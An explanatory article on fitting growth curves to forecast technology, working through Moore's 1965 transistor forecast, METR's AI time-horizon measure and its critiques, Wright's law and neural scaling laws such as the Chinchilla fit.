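# Fitting Growth Curves to Forecast Technological and AI Progress

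## How a fitted curve becomes a forecast

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements of a quantity and extending the curve to predict future values. In technology, forecasters usually apply it to performance and cost, such as how many components a chip will hold, what a unit of some product will cost to make and, in recent years, what AI systems will be able to do. Fitting the curve takes minutes, but deciding how far to trust the forecast takes much longer. A good place to begin is a case with very few data points and a known outcome.

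In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, who ran research at the Californian chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the next ten years of the semiconductor components industry. The integrated circuit, a single piece of silicon carrying several transistors and other components, was only a few years old and cost more than the same circuit built from separate parts. Expert opinion offered little guidance. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalls a 1964 conference panel at which one executive forecast an output of 750 million logic gates a year, another forecast 250,000 gates per wafer (the silicon disc from which makers cut chips), and a third forecast a cost of $10 per wafer. Together, these forecasts implied that the industry would need 3,000 wafers a year and spend $30,000 making them. Moore thought at the time that the forecast of 750 million gates a year was perceptive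 and that 250,000 gates per wafer was ridiculous, but the industry later reached 250,000 gates per wafer and produced far more than 750 million gates a year.

Moore based his own forecast on cost. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explained that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. At any date, therefore, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component, and he put that number at about 50 in 1965. He plotted five points, the first for 1959, found that the number had grown "at a rate of roughly a factor of two per year", and extended the line to 1975, when it would reach 65,000 (64 doubled ten times is 65,536). He also checked that such a chip was physically possible. At the tolerances manufacturers already worked to, a quarter of a million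 components would fit on a square inch, so 65,000 would take up about a quarter of a square inch, and wafers were already an inch or more across.

### The logarithmic axis

Moore used a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step upward multiplies the number of components by the same factor, in his case two. A number's height on this axis is its base-2 logarithm, which is how many doublings it takes to reach that number from 1, so 8 sits at height 3, 64 at height 6 and 65,536 at height 16. On an ordinary axis, where each equal step adds the same number of components, a graph tall enough to show 65,000 would crowd his five points together at the bottom.

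An exponential trend, which grows by the same factor in each equal period, becomes a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The slope of the line is its rise per year. With base-2 logarithms, the slope is the number of doublings per year, and the doubling time is one divided by the slope. With natural logarithms, which many analysts use, the doubling time is ln 2, about 0.693, divided by the slope.

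This convenience can hide how far a forecast extrapolates. Moore later admitted that his "rather obscure" scale made it hard to see that he was extrapolating from sixty components to sixty thousand. On graph paper, ten more steps look like a modest extension of the six already there.

### A fit worked by hand

The 1965 graph does not name the chips behind its points. Laws (2019), in *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore’s Law Artifacts*, identified the likely chips from a 1967 photograph and a note in Moore's handwriting, and EEJournal's *Moore’s Law and the Seven Devices* lists their component counts. Four of the five counts match the plotted points. The chip in the photograph for 1963 has 33 components, too many to match the graph, so the 18 below is the value Laws read from the height of Moore's point.

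| Year | Components | Logarithm (base 2) | Height of fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 1962 | 7 | 2.81 | 2.99 | −0.18 |
| 1963 | 18 | 4.17 | 3.98 | +0.19 |
| 1964 | 34 | 5.09 | 4.98 | +0.11 |
| 1965 | 58 | 5.86 | 5.98 | −0.12 |

A residual is the gap between a data point and the fitted curve. On a logarithmic axis this gap represents a ratio, so the +0.19 for 1963 means that the chip had about 14% more components than the line gives for that year. The standard method for fitting the line is least squares, which chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals, as Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos explain in the section *Least squares estimation* of their forecasting textbook. Squaring stops positive and negative gaps from cancelling, and it makes one large miss count for more than several small ones.

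For a straight line the answer needs only arithmetic. Count the years from 1959, so that the dates $x$ are 0, 3, 4, 5 and 6, with an average of 3.6. The logarithms $y$ average 3.58. For each point, multiply its distance from the average date by its distance from the average logarithm, add up the five products, and divide by the sum of the squared distances in time:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2} = \frac{21.17}{21.20} = 0.998$$

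That is 0.998 doublings a year, or a doubling time of just over twelve months. A least-squares line always passes through the point of averages, so its height in 1959 is 3.58 − 0.998 × 3.6, or −0.01.

Extending the line by five years to 1970, eleven years after the start, gives 10.97, and 2 to the power 10.97 is about 2,000 components. Another five years gives about 64,000, close to Moore's figure. His article also contains a second estimate for 1970, about 1,000 components, which he took from projected cost curves. Moore's two extrapolations in the same four-page article therefore already differ by a factor of two halfway through the ten-year forecast.

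R² measures how closely the line follows the points, as the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for, from 0 to 1. The squared residuals here add up to 0.093, and the squared differences between the logarithms and their average add up to 21.2, so R² is 1 − 0.093/21.2, or 0.996. This looks like an excellent fit, but it depends partly on which chip represents each year. Using the 33-component chip from the photograph for 1963 lowers R² only to 0.96 but raises the forecast for 1975 from 64,000 to about 83,000.

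All of this is in-sample accuracy, which measures how well the line matches the points used to fit it, whereas out-of-sample accuracy uses points left out of the fit. The 1967 photograph supplies two such points. For 1966, the line gives 126 components, and the chip had 125. For 1967, it gives 252, and Laws estimated 264 from a picture of the chip. These close matches one and two years out are evidence for the line that the R² of 0.996 could not provide, but they are little evidence that a forecast ten years ahead would be accurate.

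Hyndman and Athanasopoulos note in *Evaluating forecast accuracy* that a model that fits its own data well will not necessarily forecast well. They recommend holding back some of the data as a test, ideally covering a period at least as long as the longest forecast. Moore had six years of data and was asked to forecast ten, so he could not have followed that advice. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, goes further and tells forecasters not to use R² at all.

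### 1975

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, plotted what had happened in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) and reported that complexity had "approximately doubled every year" since the first integrated circuits. The highest point on his plot was a 16,384-bit charge-coupled device (CCD), a memory that stores each bit as a small packet of electric charge. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), a later review of his own record, Moore put that chip at 32,000 components, half the forecast. Starting from about 60 components, the industry had achieved nine doublings instead of ten.

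Whether that is a good result depends on how the forecast is used. It was excellent as an estimate of the growth rate, since nine doublings in ten years make a doubling time of a little over thirteen months, and the forecast had twelve. But a manufacturer who had planned around 65,000 components would have been off by half. The comparison also flatters the forecast, because Moore had forecast the count at which components are cheapest and checked it against the most complex chips on sale. He had reasoned in 1965 that the two counts had to be close, but according to an article from the Electrochemical Society, the CCD was well outside the mainstream, and the largest memory in general use had fewer than half as many transistors. The article also counts the forecast of 65,000 as technically fulfilled on that same CCD, so people disagreed even about how many components the chip had.

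In his 1975 paper, Moore revised his forecast by breaking past growth into its sources rather than extending the yearly doubling. Complexity on the yearly-doubling line had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to circuit and device designers' cleverness in squeezing out wasted space. The working parts of a charge-coupled device already lay almost side by side, so he thought such cleverness could add at most another factor of four. As that source of growth ran out, he expected the rate to fall to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

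The two-year figure is rounded. A factor of 640 over sixteen years is 9.3 doublings, or one about every 21 months. Moore wrote in 1995 that he had halved the rate because he did not trust the data enough to attribute more than half the progress to chip size and finer lines. Over the next twenty years, chips followed the unrounded rate more closely than the two-year one.

His timing was worse. He predicted that the slowdown would take five years, because he knew that Intel had a CCD memory four times as large nearly ready and a still larger one in development, which would have kept growth at the old rate. Intel never sold them, because alpha particles from the packaging material erased the stored charge and made CCDs unusable as memories. The rate changed at once. Five years of yearly doubling multiply a count by 32, while five years at the slower rate multiply it by less than six. Moore said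 in 2006, "I knew too much." His argument about causes had improved on the fitted line, but his inside knowledge of the next two products undid part of that improvement.

In the same paper, Moore also extrapolated the size of wafers, remarking that they had grown about as fast as chips and could be expected to keep growing. A colleague at Intel later calculated that this implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000. In 2006 the industry was using 300-millimetre wafers, about 12 inches across.

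### The same practice in AI

AI forecasters took up the method because they too faced rapid progress, little agreement about where it was heading, and no long series of measurements. Systems now reach the top of individual benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) so quickly that no single benchmark can place a model from 2019 and one from 2025 on the same scale. To compare models across those years, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. This is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The researchers fitted a least-squares line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates and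 found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months.

The extension works as it did for chips. A month of human work is 167 hours, about six and a half doublings beyond o3. At 207 days per doubling, that would take about three years and eight months, until around the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues give a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031. Most of that range is later because o3 was above the fitted line, so extrapolating from o3 gives an earlier date than extrapolating from the line. They also note that the trend may have steepened since 2024, in which case the older models lower the fitted slope.

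Moore and METR, sixty years apart, had to settle the same six matters, whether or not they considered each one. They had to choose a measure, which for Moore was components per chip at the lowest cost per component. Both put calendar time on the horizontal axis, though they could have used money spent or units produced. Both fitted a straight line on a logarithmic axis. They also had to choose which years to fit, and Moore went back to a single transistor to get a fifth point. The fifth matter was the error range. Moore gave none, and wrote thirty years later that he had not expected much precision. The last was testing the curve on data not used to fit it, which in Moore's case took ten years to arrive.

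## Choosing the quantity to plot

Moore plotted the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest, but people now use the name Moore's law for several other quantities, which have grown at different rates. In his 1965 article, the cost curves behind his lower estimate for 1970 imply that the number he plotted would double every 14 months. They also imply that the cost per component would halve every 18 months, in line with his expectation that it would fall to a tenth in five years. The best-known version, a doubling of computing performance every 18 months, came from David House, an Intel executive, who reasoned that chips would have more and faster transistors.

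For decades it hardly mattered whether a forecaster plotted transistor count or clock speed, because smaller transistors also switched faster. Then the growth in clock speed slowed sharply. In 2004 Intel sold a processor that ran at 3.8 gigahertz, or 3.8 billion cycles a second, and twenty years later its fastest desktop chips ran at about 6 gigahertz. Transistor counts kept doubling every two years or so, with the extra transistors going into more processor cores and more memory, so a forecaster who extended that trend from 2004 was about right. Clock speed had also climbed steeply for decades, but a forecaster who expected it to keep pace with transistor counts after 2004 would have predicted nearly 4,000 gigahertz, which is several hundred times too high.

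Some measures force a shape on the trend regardless of how the technology develops. A test score cannot pass 100%, so a curve of test scores has to level off even if the systems taking the test keep improving. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post of December 2025 on the forum LessWrong, gave an example using all of METR's tasks together, on which OpenAI's o3 scored 66%, its GPT-5 70% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 75%. The top score rose nine points between April and November 2025, and a straight line through the first and last scores reaches 100% in the summer of 2027. But the same results, converted into METR's time horizons, give Opus 4.5 about twice the horizon of GPT-5 and three times that of o3.

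Task selection also distorts the curve. Kwa and colleagues point out that test makers often choose tasks because current AI systems fail them, so the curve starts near zero. The timing of its rise therefore depends partly on the choice of tasks.

One remedy is to plot the log-odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no ceiling. On this scale the step from 50% to 90% is 2.2 and the step from 90% to 99% is 2.4, so gains near the top no longer look negligible. But log-odds are not intuitive. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses a related method to combine many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), explains that Epoch can merge many benchmarks because its score is not tied to anything outside them, which also makes the score harder to interpret.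 METR made the opposite choice and expressed ability in hours of human work.

### From test results to hours

METR starts with a set of tasks, originally 170, nearly all involving software. They range from picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes a person 3 seconds, to making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, which takes 8 hours. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation falls in between, at 9 minutes. The 66 shortest tasks form a group called SWAA. Another group, RE-Bench, contains machine-learning research problems, each rated at 8 hours.

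Next, researchers time people doing the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours, whereas an ordinary average would be two and a half. Kwa and colleagues had no human times for 21 tasks, so they used researchers' estimates.

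Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to that fall, separately for each system. If $t$ is the length of the task, the probability of success is

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

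The fit chooses two numbers for each system. One is $h$, the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when $t$ equals $h$. The other is $\beta$, which sets how steeply success falls with length. A system with a horizon of one hour and a $\beta$ of 1 should succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, a third of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Solving the formula for a success rate of 80% gives the 80% time horizon:

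$$h_{80} = h \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, but their doubling time was almost the same, at 204 days against 207. Requiring a higher success rate therefore lowers the trend line but barely changes its slope. The agreement between the doubling times is weaker evidence than it looks. Thomas Kwa explains in *Clarifying Limitations of Time Horizon* (METR, January 2026) that the success curve has only two parameters, which cannot fit its top and bottom separately. A system that improves on the hardest tasks can even end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the curve fitted to its results becomes shallower.

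The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a human, and an AI system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much sooner. The figure also depends on which humans are timed. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times predicted and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for which engineers had estimated the time to fix rather than measured it. The horizon there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for systems released in 2024. The likely reason is that the estimates were too short for the easiest bugs, which lowers the horizons of the weaker, older systems and makes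 the fitted line steeper.

Time horizons can differ much more between fields. According to Kwa's note for METR, horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, while those for operating a computer by looking at its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. On one set of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should track the hours an engineer needs, did not predict whether an AI system would succeed. METR has therefore not measured a time horizon for AI in general.

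### The same AI systems on a new set of tasks

In January 2026, METR released *Time Horizon 1.1*, an enlarged set of 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 that were confusing or easy to cheat on, and revised another 53. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched testing software, but a comparison on the same tasks showed that the switch accounted for little of the change in the horizons below, which are in minutes.

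| AI system | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

None of these AI systems had changed, but the horizon estimates for the older ones fell and those for the newer ones rose. This made the line steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Over three years, doubling every 165 days multiplies the horizon by about 100, while doubling every 131 days multiplies it by more than 300. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but this is a weak check because METR had not rerun the three oldest systems and used their old values in both fits.

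METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers the new set better overall. It notes that 131 days lies inside the old error range of 129 to 211 days, but warns that this is not reassuring. That range allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while most of the 228 tasks in the new set were also in the old one. Replacing only some of the tasks moved the estimate almost to the edge of the range METR had expected from replacing all of them.

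The added long tasks narrowed the error ranges. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, people had completed only 5 of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. If METR's staff consistently overestimate the length of long tasks, the horizons for recent systems are too long and progress in 2025 looks faster than it was.

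### Different analyses of the same attempts

Two months later, in *Impact of Modelling Assumptions on Time Horizon Results*, METR examined how much its results depended on how it analysed the data. It had just removed a mistaken penalty on steep curves from its fitting program, which shortened the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. Most of the tests concerned Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and therefore the fewest tasks longer than its horizon to constrain its fitted curve.

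The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems sometimes fail trivial ones. A single failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success counts against the fit about three times as heavily as a failure where it predicts 90%. The fitting program compensates by making the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. To measure this effect, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 had succeeded in every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

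METR then tried about a dozen other ways to draw the success curve, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and a simple moving average. For recent systems, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI system best predicted results on held-out groups of tasks, apparently because estimating a separate steepness for each system added more noise than information.

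The choice of tasks mattered more. About 15% of them are public, so a developer could have trained on them. Leaving these out changed most 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop of almost five hours came from RE-Bench, whose five remaining problems are all public. Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt at one of them, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at that kind of optimisation problem. If so, the 12-hour estimate reflects real ability, but it still depends heavily on five tasks.

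The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. In noisy data the highest values tend to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. To correct for this, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. METR could not rule out a true reduction in the horizon of anywhere from zero to 60%.

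| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 2.25. That is a large difference when describing what Opus 4.6 can do, but at 131 days per doubling it amounts to only about five months of progress. Kwa and colleagues used this reasoning to argue for trusting the slope more than any single horizon. An easy set of tasks raises every system's horizon, which shifts the line up without changing its slope. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reached a similar conclusion about ignoring the large variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length.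 Accounting for this variation shortens the horizons, but he found that it changes forecast dates by no more than about a year.

The argument fails when an error affects only some of the systems. According to METR, noise in the task lengths made no substantial difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so correcting for it lowers the newest points and leaves the older ones about where they were. The March 2023 GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes. A line from there to Opus 4.6 in February 2026 has a doubling time of about 141 days with the standard figure for Opus 4.6 and about 168 days with the lowest one. The new set of tasks changed the doubling time by roughly as much in the opposite direction.

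### Does the method make the line straight?

*How to game the METR plot*, by shash42, raises the more basic objection that a few tasks can change a system's measured horizon. During 2025 the leading systems had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's original set contained just 14 tasks of that length. Most were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, as anyone could learn from a published list. A company that trained its systems on such material, for whatever reason, would gain a longer horizon from one or two extra successes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes because it solved none of the six lasting two to four hours.

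METR's check on private tasks addresses only part of this, since a company can train on a type of problem without having seen the tasks themselves. Kwa concedes in his note for METR that benchmark makers mostly write tasks that AI systems cannot do yet but might manage in a year or two, which may favour the systems. He also concedes that any task a program can mark can be used for training.

Shash42 also suspected that the exponential trend was built into the method. He recovered the same straight line on a logarithmic axis using only each system's overall score, the spread of task lengths and a fixed $\beta$ of 0.7, without looking at which tasks a system had solved. He concluded that the trend followed almost automatically from assuming a logistic curve.

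A METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, replied in the comments that refitting the data with a deliberately crude curve still gave exponential growth. The employee said the trend instead arises because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over a logarithmic scale of length, overall scores on them have risen at a roughly steady rate, and longer tasks are consistently harder for AI systems.

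The range from one second to 30 hours spans almost 17 doublings. Suppose tasks are spread evenly over those doublings, and a system solves every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Each doubling of the horizon then adds about 6 percentage points to the system's score, so if the score rises by the same number of points each year, the horizon grows by the same factor each year. Under these assumptions, which don't involve a logistic curve, the nine-point gap between o3 and Opus 4.5 corresponds to one and a half doublings, or a factor of 2.8. This is close to the factor of three that METR's full method gives.

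Another commenter dropped the assumed curve and estimated the success rate at each task length only from tasks of similar length. The error ranges widened, because tasks of very different length no longer helped to locate the 50% point, but the overall trend was similar. Shash42 replied that he was now inclined to think the logistic curve did not matter. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a later study from outside METR, applied the method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and calls the logistic "a convenient functional form". Using a curve in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take left the ranking of AI systems almost unchanged and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

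The critics were wrong on this point, because the method would have shown a slowdown if there had been one. If new systems had not solved longer tasks than their predecessors, the line would have been flat. The critics' complaint about the small number of tasks was valid, and METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 later confirmed it.

### Equal multiples and equal steps

The commenter who supplied the 66% and 75% scores accepted that the trend was real but asked what a doubling means. Intelligence has no natural unit. A chess player with twice another's rating is not twice as good, and the commenter doubted that Opus 4.5 was three times as capable as o3. If the times people need to complete the items in most tests are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, then converting almost any steady rise in scores into hours produces exponential growth. In that case, he suggested, "maybe too much is being proven".

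Nguyen and Fithian turned part of this into a question that data can answer. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises by the same amount each time its human time doubles. They replaced this assumption with a curve estimated from the results themselves:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the ability of the AI system and $f$ converts human time into difficulty. METR's method in effect makes $f$ a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let $f$ be any smooth function that never decreases, and fitted it to the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Their fuller version also uses which systems solved each task to estimate its difficulty, and accounts for repeated attempts giving much the same information. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one system at one task would have been all successes or all failures, but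 83% were.

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI system than one that takes 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot.

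The new method predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than the straight-line version on all twelve measures. The gain comes largely from six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest systems, so the finding has little bearing on the most recent points on the plot.

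Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities, $\alpha$, directly. After rescaling, these matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's straight-line assumption appears to give a good measure of ability but somewhat wrong task lengths in the middle of the scale. The corrected horizons describe more accurately which tasks an AI system can do, but a doubling of the corrected horizon represents different gains in ability at different points on the scale.

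On the ability scale, the same history is roughly linear, with AI systems gaining about the same amount each year. The growth becomes exponential when METR expresses it in hours. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth, and they point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the method cannot have imposed a trend over time. Forecasting when AI systems will handle week-long software tasks requires the horizons in hours. It is harder to tell whether progress is speeding up, because the answer can depend on whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with the time a task takes humans.

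Nobody yet knows whether the roughly straight relationship between human time and difficulty continues beyond 30 hours, the length of METR's longest task. The horizon avoids the 100% ceiling of an ordinary test only while there are tasks that AI systems still fail, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* called even the enlarged task set nearly saturated. METR's tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still listed that set as the current one in August. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why new, longer tasks should follow the same relationship. If they fall on another flat stretch, where difficulty barely rises with human time, the horizon could leap with little gain in ability. If difficulty rises steeply instead, the horizon could stall while AI systems went on improving.

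## Choosing what to plot it against: time, production or computing power

Moore and METR both plotted progress against the calendar, which is convenient because past dates are easy to look up and future dates need no forecast. But chips and AI systems improve because companies hire researchers, buy equipment and make more of the product, so a trend against the calendar continues only if those efforts keep growing as they did before. A forecaster can instead plot progress against a likely driver, such as the number of units made or the computing power used in training. This makes the assumption explicit, but to get a date, the forecaster has to predict how fast the driver will grow.

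### Moore's law and Wright's law

Two formulas for the cost of making one unit of a product show the difference. The generalised Moore's law makes cost fall exponentially with time:

$$c(t) = c_0\,e^{-mt}$$

Here $c_0$ is the starting cost and $m$ is the rate of decline. The date is the only input, so the formula gives the same cost for 2035 whether the industry booms or shuts down.

Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of making aeroplanes, proposed the other formula in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost depends on cumulative production $x$, the total number of units ever made:

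$$c(x) = c_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-w}$$

Each doubling of $x$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-w}$, so cost falls by a fixed percentage per doubling. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing, and cumulative production roughly measures how much practice they have had.

Sahal noticed in 1979 that the two laws can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, so that $x = x_0 e^{gt}$. Solving for time gives $t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{x}{x_0}$, and putting this into Moore's formula gives

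$$c = c_0\,e^{-\frac{m}{g}\ln(x/x_0)} = c_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-m/g}$$

This is Wright's law with $w = m/g$. If a product's cost falls 10% a year while its cumulative production grows 30% a year, then $m$ is −ln 0.9, or 0.105, $g$ is ln 1.3, or 0.262, and $w$ is about 0.40. Since $2^{-0.40}$ is about 0.76, cost falls 24% each time cumulative production doubles. Both laws fit this history perfectly, and they give the same forecast as long as cumulative production keeps growing 30% a year. The table shows what happens to a product that costs $100 today if the growth rate changes.

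| Yearly growth in cumulative production | Yearly fall in cost, Moore's law | Yearly fall in cost, Wright's law | Cost after ten years, Moore's law | Cost after ten years, Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 15% | $35 | $20 |
| 30% | 10% | 10% | $35 | $35 |
| 10% | 10% | 4% | $35 | $68 |

Cumulative production reacts slowly to a change in sales. If the factories in this example stopped expanding and made the same number of units every year, growth in cumulative production would drop from 30% to 23% in the first year and would not fall below 10% until the seventh. The two forecasts would therefore stay close for a while even after a sharp change in the market.

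Real technologies behave much like the example. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected data on costs and production for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the directly measured value of $w$ was close to $m/g$. The two laws therefore forecast about equally well in their tests.

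Putting both time and production into one formula does not settle which of them matters. When time and the logarithm of production rise in step, the data cannot show how much each contributed to the fall in cost. Nagy and colleagues tried such a formula and found that it fitted past data well, but they dropped it from their comparison because its forecasting errors were so large and erratic.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) showed mathematically that, if Wright's law is true, its forecasts improve when production has grown quickly in some years and slowly in others. A forecaster can then check whether costs fell faster when production grew faster. But cumulative production rose smoothly for most of the 51 products and technologies in the paper's data.

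They also review reasons to doubt that production lowers costs. Cheaper products sell better, so falling costs may raise production. Some technologies have improved a great deal with little production, and Magee and colleagues found in 2016 that costs fell exponentially even in fields where experience, measured by yearly patents, had not grown exponentially. Whether production lowers costs matters most to a government deciding whether to subsidise a technology. Wright's law, unlike Moore's law, can estimate how much cheaper the extra production would make the technology, but the estimate is only good if production causes the savings. For a business-as-usual forecast, Lafond and colleagues consider time just as good a predictor as production, and more convenient. Their tests of Wright's law used the true production figures for the years being forecast, which a real forecaster would have to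 guess.

### Scaling laws in AI

AI researchers, unlike historians of manufacturing, can vary the driver deliberately. They train a series of models in the same way, changing only the model size or the amount of data, and measure the results. The formulas they fit to these runs are called neural scaling laws.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls predictably as developers increase the size of the model, the data and the computing power, or compute, that they spend on training. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

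$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. As in Wright's law, each fraction falls by a fixed percentage every time the $N$ or $D$ in it doubles. $E$ is a floor that adding parameters or data cannot lower.

Developers had to decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute $C$ between a larger model and more data. Compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, and minimising the formula for a given $C$ makes the best model size proportional to $C^a$, where $a = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. If $a$ is one half, model and data should grow at the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models, while Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow equally. Hoffmann's team tested this by training Chinchilla,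 which has 70 billion parameters and used about 20 tokens per parameter.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that later researchers traced the disagreement largely to technical details, such as which parameters Kaplan and colleagues had counted and whether they had tuned the training procedure for each model size. The paper's own checks support Hoffmann's advice.

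Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to reach that advice. Two compared training runs directly, and the third fitted the formula above. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) repeated the third. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph, then left out five extreme points.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
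|---|---|---|
| Floor $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| $A$ | 406 | 482 |
| $B$ | 411 | 2,085 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| $\beta$ | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| $a$ | 0.454 | 0.513 |

The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, which contradicted both the other two methods and how Hoffmann and colleagues had trained it. The new fit gives about 20. The two fits give similar losses for Chinchilla itself, 1.92 with the original values and 1.97 with the new ones. But the loss is 0.23 above the floor in the original fit and 0.16 above it in the new one, so the original fit left over 40% more room for improvement.

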